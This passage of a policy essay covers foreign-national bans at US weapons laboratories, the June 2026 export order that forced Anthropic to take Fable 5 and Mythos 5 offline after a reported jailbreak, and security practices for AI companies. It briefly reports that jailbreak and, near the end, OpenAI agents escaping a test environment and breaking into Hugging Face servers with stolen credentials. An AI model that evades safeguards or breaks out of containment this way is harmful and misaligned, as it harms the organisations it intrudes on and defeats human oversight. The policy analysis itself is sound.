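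Before the ban, access to unclassified work depended mainly on the subject and on a review of the individual. The Department of Energy's previous order required each request to indicate whether it involved a sensitive subject. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* describes this category, which still exists, as including export-controlled topics, research that the department restricts through its list of risky technologies, and some controlled information, such as details of critical energy infrastructure.

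Before the ban, people from sensitive countries already faced more checks and longer waits, but officials could still approve someone whose record and project raised no concerns. As recently as 2018, Congress tried to improve this system. It told the department to test for two years whether it could carry out background reviews itself, and to compare its speed and effectiveness with those of the intelligence agencies and the FBI.

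Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the department's science programmes in President Trump's first term, argued in February 2025 for changing the default at the other laboratories too. He proposed that the department ban citizens of adversary countries and grant waivers where needed, instead of reviewing and approving each request, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025).

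Suppose three postdocs want to work on the same unclassified experiment at LANSCE. One is French, one is a Chinese citizen with a green card, and one is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa. Los Alamos can admit the first two after the usual review. It must turn away the third unless the energy secretary grants a waiver, even if that person has the cleanest record of the three.

The third postdoc could still apply to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory in California that does not design weapons. Berkeley Lab advises its staff to allow 60 days for the department to review someone from a sensitive country, and to add the same time to their hiring schedules. The review recurs every two years. On-site job interviews also require approval, so some groups interview by video first. Employees from the countries the department considers riskiest may not host visitors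 from any sensitive country.

These rules have become stricter. In late 2025 the department began requiring most reviews of people from sensitive countries to take place before they got access rather than afterwards. That December, Jefferson Lab (2025), a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, warned its users about changes in vetting. But a Chinese or Russian scientist can still pass the review at either laboratory. The difference is smaller for Iranians and North Koreans, because Berkeley generally excludes citizens of countries the US government designates as state sponsors of terrorism.

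### Visitor counts and theft

Supporters of the ban often cite the number of visitors from China and Russia. The figures in the table below come from Ambrose's *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (2024), the Washington Free Beacon, the trade publication MeriTalk, and IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). All of them cover the Energy Department's whole laboratory system, not just the three weapons laboratories.

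| Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | More than 8,000 | Chinese and Russian citizens granted access, out of about 40,000 foreign users |
| September 2021 to August 2024 | 28,028 Chinese, 1,608 Russian, 304 Iranian | Visitors, or possibly visits |
| Fiscal 2024 | 3,200 | Chinese citizens approved for access to sites and projects |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,900 | Short visits by Chinese citizens |
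| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,300 | Long research assignments held by Chinese citizens |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 2,100 | Jobs held by Chinese citizens |
| Fiscal 2025 | More than 5,000 | Times that Chinese citizens used a user facility, in person or remotely |

Adding these numbers together would be wrong, because one scientist might have a job at a laboratory and also use its instruments a dozen times in a year. The short visits and long assignments in fiscal 2025 add up to 3,200, the same as the year before, so the numbers may have held steady or senators may have used the same data for both years. The fiscal 2025 figures are also little help in judging the ban's effect, because the fiscal year began in October 2024 and was more than half over when the ban took effect.

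The counts measure how many people had the opportunity to take something, not how many took it. At the hearing, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, used them to make a different argument, that about one in five foreign visitors was Chinese or Russian while American scientists got no comparable access in return. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but the United States may benefit from a visitor's work even if China refuses to admit Americans.

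Dabbar testified that Chinese citizens employed at the department's laboratories had stolen inventions and taken them to China to sell. He also described one who used a job at a national laboratory to join an important quantum project at another federal agency. Senator Mike Lee of Utah, the committee's chairman, said that former researchers from the department were helping China to develop hypersonic missiles and warheads that penetrate deep underground.

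The speakers gave few names or details. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico objected that the committee had always discussed the subject in classified sessions and could not properly respond in public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many thefts happened at the three weapons laboratories, or how many of the people involved would have been subject to the ban. The ban would not have applied to Wen Ho Lee, a US citizen. Geraldine Richmond, an American chemist who held Dabbar's former responsibilities under President Biden, told the senators about a letter offering $40,000 for an hour's work, as an example of how China recruits.

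Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, made a better argument for restricting visitors even when research is open. She told the committee that scientists don't publish everything they learn. Visitors can take away unpublished data and practical knowledge of how to do an experiment and what didn't work. This answers the objection that there is nothing to steal from research that will soon be published.

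Supporters also point out that Chinese law can require citizens to give information to the state, whatever their intentions. A review of someone's past can't rule out future pressure. But the law also applies to Chinese citizens with green cards, who may have family in China whom officials can threaten. Cotton said permanent residents were not the people he was worried about. They have usually committed themselves to life in the United States, which may make them harder to pressure, but the legal argument alone doesn't justify treating them differently.

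Puglisi warned that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only help China, and proposed faster approval for visiting researchers who accept a clear set of rules.

### Objections

In 2024 the Energy Department objected to Rubio's wider proposal to ban these visitors from every national laboratory. A spokesperson told Ambrose that it would have a "significant impact" on the laboratories. The White House separately opposed the ban at the weapons laboratories. It argued that existing screening protected sensitive information, and that a ban would severely limit talks with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

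Congress partly dealt with the second concern by exempting nonproliferation exchanges held under a treaty or another binding agreement. An informal meeting between American and Russian weapons experts in a non-public area would still need a waiver. Experts can meet somewhere else, but a Russian specialist can't easily judge a new detector without seeing it work.

Scientists and some senators worry more about recruitment. Richmond told the committee that 60% of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians in the United States were born abroad. She urged senators to distinguish publishable science from research whose theft would cause real economic damage. Heinrich pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who worked on the atomic bomb, had come from countries the United States fought in the Second World War.

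These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The 60% includes people from every country, many of whom are now US citizens. Fermi and Bethe had settled in the United States, so an exemption for permanent residents might have covered them. The ban mainly affects people who don't yet have a green card, such as a Chinese doctoral student at an American university who wants a postdoctoral job. By the time the student gets a green card, a company or another university may have hired them. The weapons laboratories already have trouble recruiting computer scientists, so even a small loss could matter in that field.

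Mason's figure suggests that the direct loss at Los Alamos was small, though it may have been large in some research groups. The indirect loss is harder to estimate. If green-card holders and citizens conclude that the laboratories don't want them, applications could fall, as they did among Asian Americans after the Wen Ho Lee case. Nobody seems to have published application figures from before and after April 2025 that would show whether they have fallen.

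### Proposals to extend the ban

Some members of Congress want to apply a similar ban to every national laboratory. The main proposal is the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which Cotton, Lee and other senators introduced in March 2025. *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) reports that Harrigan is leading the House version, drafted in July 2026.

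| Measure | Status | Where it applies | Who or what is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 ban | Law | NNSA facilities at the three laboratories, and certain weapons and naval sites | US citizens, permanent residents, some inspections and exchanges; waivers possible |
| Energy Department order, March 2026 | Department rule | Any facility of the three laboratories, and the same weapons and naval sites | Areas open to the public; waivers possible |
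| GATE Act | Proposed | All 17 national laboratories | US citizens and permanent residents; waivers possible |
| Funding amendment, June 2026 | Proposed | All 17 national laboratories | Laboratory employees and permanent residents; no waivers |

The GATE Act would add Cuba to the list of countries. It would clearly apply to remote users, because it covers access to a laboratory's information and technology as well as its premises. The U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026) would both end existing access on the day the act became law, whereas the laboratories had almost four months to prepare for the 2025 ban.

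The bills' waiver would be easier to obtain in some ways than the 2025 law's. The energy secretary would have to certify that the benefits to the United States outweigh the security and economic risks, a test that a purely scientific visit could pass. The department would notify Congress up to 30 days after granting the waiver instead of 30 days before the visit. The bills require the secretary only to consult a senior FBI official, although Kredo reported that visitors would need clearance from both the department and the FBI. The bills also leave the 2025 law in place, so a visitor to Los Alamos would probably still have to meet its stricter conditions.

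Rep. Austin Scott of Georgia proposed a simpler and harsher rule in June 2026, as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would deny Energy Department money to any national laboratory that admits a visitor from certain countries to a non-public area. Because the amendment exempts employees, a laboratory could keep a Chinese staff scientist who uses its instruments daily, but could lose that money for admitting a Chinese professor to a non-public area for one afternoon.

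Senators have also pressed the department to act without a new law. In January 2026, eleven of them asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban Chinese citizens from the laboratories, according to *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), from Senator Cotton's office. They were particularly concerned about the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to use AI and its supercomputers to speed up research. Cotton and Lee wrote again on 23 June to ask what the department was doing to reduce remote access and whether it planned to limit Chinese participation in unclassified research. The letters have no legal force, but the department could tighten its own order in response. AIP reported that NASA had restricted Chinese citizens' access to its facilities and networks through internal action rather than legislation.

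The case for a ban is weaker at a laboratory like Berkeley than at Los Alamos. A visitor to Los Alamos may meet people who design weapons, and the ban there affected perhaps a hundred people. Much more of the work at the other laboratories is open. Chinese citizens hold many of the 2,100 jobs there and accounted for many of the 5,000 uses of shared instruments. A rule based on subject matter could protect the most valuable quantum or fusion research at these laboratories while admitting a chemist whose results will be public within a year.

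## The June 2026 order that barred Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models

The ban at the weapons laboratories named four countries, and the laboratories had almost four months to prepare for it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a much broader order to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. From that evening Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national without a green card, including its own employees, use its two newest models. It could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for every customer.

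### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers.

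Officials were already uneasy about who had access to an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off the telecoms company's access soon after the government asked.

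Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Accounts of the next day differ. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

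### Why showing something to a foreigner can be an export

US export law covers information as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A California chip company may need the same licence to show a controlled design to an Indian engineer on its staff as to send the design to India, because the engineer could memorise it and take it home. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

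Green-card holders don't count as foreign persons under the rule. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, the order didn't apply to Andrej Karpathy, a prominent Anthropic researcher, because he has a green card, despite a rumour that he had lost access to the company's models.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in private and without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department had earlier used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter was its first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

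Lawyers were surprised that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence. The rule concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Lutnick also didn't explain what military intelligence use he had in mind.

A bigger legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as receiving its technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but doesn't see the model's weights or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Its deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

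Commerce could reply that a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train a new model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review argues that the treatment of object code weakens this reply, because object code doesn't count as a controlled release just because someone could laboriously copy it. The comparison is less convincing if distillation is as practical as Anthropic's complaints suggest.

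The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign staff who work directly with the models' weights than for foreign customers who only use a model such as Fable 5. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on the weights alone would reach only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

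Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, while Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "very shaky". On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the consultation process required by the law on emerging technology, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the main legal question undecided.

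### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, so the government's case comes mostly from what officials said elsewhere. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then acted reluctantly. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

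Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying "our hands were tied". A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic's warnings supported the government's case. The company had called the first Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly, and only safeguards separated Fable 5's abilities from those of Mythos 5. Testers had found a way past some of those safeguards within days. An official could reasonably worry about what other testers would find, especially if they didn't report it. Officials also had a reason to single out Anthropic, since they told Axios that other companies' models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

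Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

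Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. The company also said the government had approved the release of Fable 5 beforehand.

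The test results are a strong answer to the claim about this jailbreak, because if attackers could get the same help from models that anyone can use, withdrawing Fable 5 kept little from them. The results do less to address the fear of a more serious jailbreak, which would unlock abilities that other models lack. Anthropic said that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those abilities, but that someone probably would eventually.

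A rule based on nationality addressed neither concern well. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic might be the person best able to fix it. Officials had wanted the models withdrawn, and export law let them force this within hours.

### What happened inside the company

The number of Anthropic employees who lost access is not public. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals but gives no figure. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to a count that Just Security cites. That count includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied overseas, none of whom the order affected, so the share of Anthropic's researchers who lost access was probably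 well below 70%.

Anthropic has not said whether any research stopped. Foreign staff could still use its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The company trained a new classifier for Fable 5 during the shutdown, so some work on that model continued, and citizens and permanent residents could do it without a licence. But Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the release, and some of them were probably foreign nationals. The order may therefore have slowed the repair the government was asking for.

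Staff were confused about the reason for the order, and one asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Managers' explanations changed several times, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relied on reporting by the New York Times. Some employees first heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw.

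Within hours of the order, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The warnings at the 1999 polygraph hearings were also predictions.

### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. The restrictions were first eased on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees still needed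 a licence to use the model meant for the public, although they no longer needed one for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company agreed to detect and report security risks, work with the government on releases of current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving either model, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The department may impose the controls again if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

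Anthropic committed to giving government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, telling officials about significant jailbreaks, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping to develop a voluntary industry standard. The new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but it also interrupts more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said that Commerce Department testers had tried the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, their view of the old safeguards supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was not an emergency.

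None of the published commitments covers foreign staff or checks on users' nationality, so the government could issue a similar order about the next model, and Anthropic might have to respond the same way. Before June, officials had considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models, but they left this out of an executive order after the industry objected, according to reporting cited by Just Security.

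### The same order at a weapons laboratory

A weapons laboratory would have had several ways to limit the damage from such an order.

| Means of limiting access | Weapons laboratories | Anthropic in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record of citizenship | Checked before a foreign national gets access to a site or network | No reliable way to check users in real time |
| Areas and badges | Foreign nationals may enter only the places in an approved plan | Of no use for customers, who connect over the internet; arrangements for staff not public |
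| Separate networks | Classified, internal and more open computing kept apart | No separate service for users known to be American |
| Written guide | Official guides show reviewers what is classified | A letter that named two models and gave no reason |

The first difference mattered most, because under the 2025 ban Los Alamos could withdraw access from only the people affected while their colleagues kept working. Anthropic could not do this with its customers, though it probably could with its employees, since an employer normally knows who needs a work visa. Just Security reports that the company did keep its foreign staff off the models.

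Anthropic already limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations, but the order restricted access by individual nationality, and an approved American bank may employ foreign engineers. Anthropic therefore had to cut off these organisations too, until Lutnick's second letter allowed the approved ones to give all their employees access.

A guide like the laboratories' would have helped with a different problem, which was that Anthropic's staff did not know whether the danger lay in the weights, in particular answers or in any use of the models at all. A scientist at Los Alamos who is unsure whether a result is classified can ask a derivative classifier and appeal against the answer. Anthropic could not have written such a guide by itself, because the government had not explained what it wanted to protect.

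The comparison is partly unfair to Anthropic, because Los Alamos doesn't offer its protected work to the public. Anthropic said its model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no company could check the nationality of that many people in an afternoon. But if Anthropic had already been running a separate service for customers whose status it had verified, it could have kept that service running.

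Internal divisions don't guarantee a measured response. Los Alamos had them in 2004, but its director still stopped nearly all work when he could have halted only the work with classified disks. Anthropic had no partial option for its customers, so it could obey the order that evening only through a total shutdown.

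## What AI developers could take from the laboratories

Even before the June 2026 order, AI developers had begun to separate open research from restricted work, which a company rule or government order limits to named staff. Of the laboratories' methods, a written guide to what is secret, with a right of appeal, would probably help these companies most for the least money. Clearances that only citizens can hold would do the most harm.

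### A written guide

Classifiers at Los Alamos work from official guides that cover details as specific as the atomic number of a sample. The nearest equivalent in AI companies' public documents is a rule for cutting text from risk reports. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* omits text that would directly help people misuse a model, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify that. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its Claude Opus 4.6 model applies the same test.

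This gives an author factors to weigh, but two careful people could still disagree about a particular sentence. A guide like the laboratories' would settle the common cases in advance. Under such a guide, a company might keep weights and unreleased training methods internal, hold back working jailbreaks until someone has fixed them, and let researchers publish descriptions of how a model misbehaves. The company would also need trained reviewers in its research groups and someone to hear appeals.

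The guide would be easy to write but hard to keep current. The government took 26 years to declassify laser fusion in stages, whereas an AI method can go from secret to widely known within months. With an outdated guide, researchers would keep protecting what their rivals had already published, as Livermore's fusion scientists did in the early 1990s. Each entry could have an expiry date, after which the subject would become open unless somebody argued for renewing the restriction.

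A guide would also show a thief what the company values most. Anthropic (2026) already handles a similar problem with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety and security goals, by publishing a redacted version and giving the full text to all full-time employees.

The Atomic Energy Act and the Energy Department determined what the laboratories had to keep secret. No statute does the same for AI. In its proposed framework for AI law, Anthropic (2026) lists the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident", but each company would still decide which training methods and research results to keep secret.

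### Separate spaces and networks

OpenAI keeps restricted projects separate through what it calls information tenting. Staff may work only on projects they have specific approval for, and internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which summarises a Financial Times report of July 2025. While developing its o1 model, OpenAI told staff not to discuss the project in open office space unless they were sure their colleagues were on it. One employee complained that "you either had everything or nothing", Design & Reuse reported. The arrangement frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. These accounts overlap so much that they may all come from the same few sources.

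The complaint resembles Oppenheimer's objection to compartmentalization in 1943. An AI developer could adopt a version of his compromise by letting everyone on a project know its aims and problems while limiting who can copy the weights.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much stricter separation would reduce productivity. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a very small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and run workloads in them to test how much productivity would fall, though it had put little effort into the physical controls. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity, which is what other developers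 would most want to know.

The main obstacle to copying the laboratories is that the weights a developer needs to protect also run a public product. A warhead design can stay in a vault for decades, but the restricted Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 use the same weights. An isolated network can protect a model until its release. After that, it protects only the copy on that network, as with OpenAI's model at Los Alamos.

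Staff may use even an unreleased model every day. Anthropic has no plans to release a model it calls Model 2, but its staff use it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Moving such a model to a closed network would also mean moving much of the company's work there.

AI developers have one advantage over the laboratories because model weights are large files. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and can leave only through a connection limited to 10 megabits a second, copying them out would take about nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. Such a limit does not protect a training method that a researcher can remember.

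OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that a new model had reached its highest category of cyber risk. The company said it monitored the model for risky actions even during training, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, OpenAI halts the process that set it off, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. This slows training, but stopping one process is far less disruptive than the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos.

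### Vetting by access instead of citizenship

AI companies already vet their staff but publish little about how. OpenAI had strengthened its vetting by July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, promised controls against basic insider risk. It treated "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" as out of scope, although the government's clearance investigations are largely meant to find such people.

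Checks on employees also miss many of the people who have access. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people who rated or wrote material for Anthropic through outside platforms could use its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors vetted them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Sandia, by contrast, applies its access rules to subcontractors' staff as well as its own.

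Copying the Q clearance would require the government to investigate each person and would exclude everyone who isn't a U.S. citizen. Excluding non-citizens would be a much greater loss for an AI company than for Los Alamos. According to a count cited in Just Security, 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China.

Khawam and Schnabel, who study how export law applies to AI, proposed an alternative in that July 2026 Just Security article. They want AI companies to adopt technology control plans, the written procedures that defence contractors and universities use to decide who may handle controlled technology. Employees whose access could do more harm would be vetted more thoroughly.

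| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a check against government lists |
| Questioning unreleased models, or running tests of weapons or cyber abilities | A review of travel, business ties and contacts with certain countries |
| Moving raw weights or disabling a model's safeguards | A more rigorous investigation, which could include a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks |

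Companies would also record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains. The logs a laboratory can keep of who opened a file would not capture this.

State law makes the deeper checks difficult. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies can't sensibly show a counterintelligence assessment to a job candidate. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting, among other forms of support.

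An employee would find it very hard to contest a recommendation that came without reasons, and the Wen Ho Lee case showed how readily people assume that the government has secret grounds for suspicion. Khawam and Schnabel don't propose an appeal, but their scheme needs one, ideally to a reviewer who can see the evidence. The most intensive checks should also cover as few people as possible, to limit the kind of false alarms that the polygraph study described.

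Vetting would not end exclusion completely. Some jobs would still need an export licence for each foreign employee, who would have to stay away from the controlled work until it was granted. Export rules have no general exception for Chinese nationals, and the separate rules on arms exports have a policy of refusing them. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep some Chinese staff out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but not away from models in general. This is much narrower than the June order. It also fits the White House's science strategy of August 2026, which, according to *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026), favours attracting foreign talent to national security fields.

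A more basic objection is that vetting achieves little if a foreign state can break in over the internet. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading AI companies can disrupt criminals and insiders but not attackers with a state's resources. Companies need to fix their networks, but attackers can also get in through people. In April 2026, according to the same article, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

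Khawam and Schnabel model their approach on export-controlled industries rather than the weapons laboratories. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* draws on federal guidelines for biological laboratories and a program that helps energy companies with cyber threats. A private company can adopt these models more easily than the weapons laboratories' system, in which the government owns the site and decides what is secret. But neither article covers how staff publish their research, something the weapons laboratories have handled for decades.

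### Review before publication

Anthropic has added a step that ordinary review at Los Alamos lacks. For its 2025 risk report, it showed the withheld passages to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and to an internal team that tested the report's arguments. It asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. They could only comment, but a company that expects an outsider to read its cuts has a reason not to hide something just because it is embarrassing.

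Two former OpenAI staff members said in 2024 that the company restricted publication for reasons other than security. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of very capable AI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

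A company that copied the laboratories would let reviewers who know the science decide what to publish, and would treat unnecessary secrecy as a mistake, as the Los Alamos handbook does. Review would delay publication, and a paper that waits three months may lose its value in a field that moves this fast. The company could set a deadline after which an undecided paper goes to a senior reviewer. It shouldn't release the paper automatically, because a mistaken release couldn't be undone.

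### Open research and a way into restricted work

The Livermore Valley Open Campus gives outside partners a building they can enter without much trouble. An AI company's partners need a model to study and seldom need a building, and released models already serve this purpose.

AI companies have been moving in the opposite direction with their newest models, by bringing outsiders into the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has made a similar commitment. Testing outside the company carries a risk that the open campus doesn't, because the outside tester works with the restricted model itself. After incidents on outside organisations' systems, Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices,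 according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

A developer could still copy the campus model by setting up a group that uses only released models, publishes after a light review, and takes visitors and new staff. The group would need its own computing budget, or it could lose access to its machines, as Venado's uncleared users did. Some of its findings might not hold for newer models.

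Such a group could give people waiting for approval worthwhile work, as unclassified projects do for Americans awaiting a clearance at the laboratories. OpenAI admits staff to restricted projects one at a time, but neither it nor Anthropic seems to have published how someone qualifies, how long it takes or how to challenge a refusal. Telling staff these things would take little effort, but it would take more to make the open projects good enough to earn promotion, so that newcomers don't feel the exile that McNamara described. Unlike the laboratories, a company could also offer foreign staff a route into most restricted work.

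### The same staff and a private owner

At Livermore, a fusion physicist and a warhead designer may use the same laser, but they have different jobs. At an AI company, the same engineers may train a model, test its dangerous abilities, prepare it for the public and write a paper about it. A fence can't easily separate this work, so the company has to set limits on particular tasks and files. This makes a clear guide more important and a separate building less important.

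An author at Los Alamos can appeal beyond the contractor to the Energy Department, but an AI company writes its own rules, profits from some of the secrets and decides what happens to employees who break the rules. The company could send appeals to a board committee or an outside reviewer, but it would have to let them overrule managers who want to protect a product.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

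In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which led to a public dispute about such rules. That July, OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation, and the third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

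When the dismissals became public on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers published a letter a week later. OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe any particular act.

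Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a separate account of each case in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and in posts online.

- Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He said the company told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
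- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that Balesni consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
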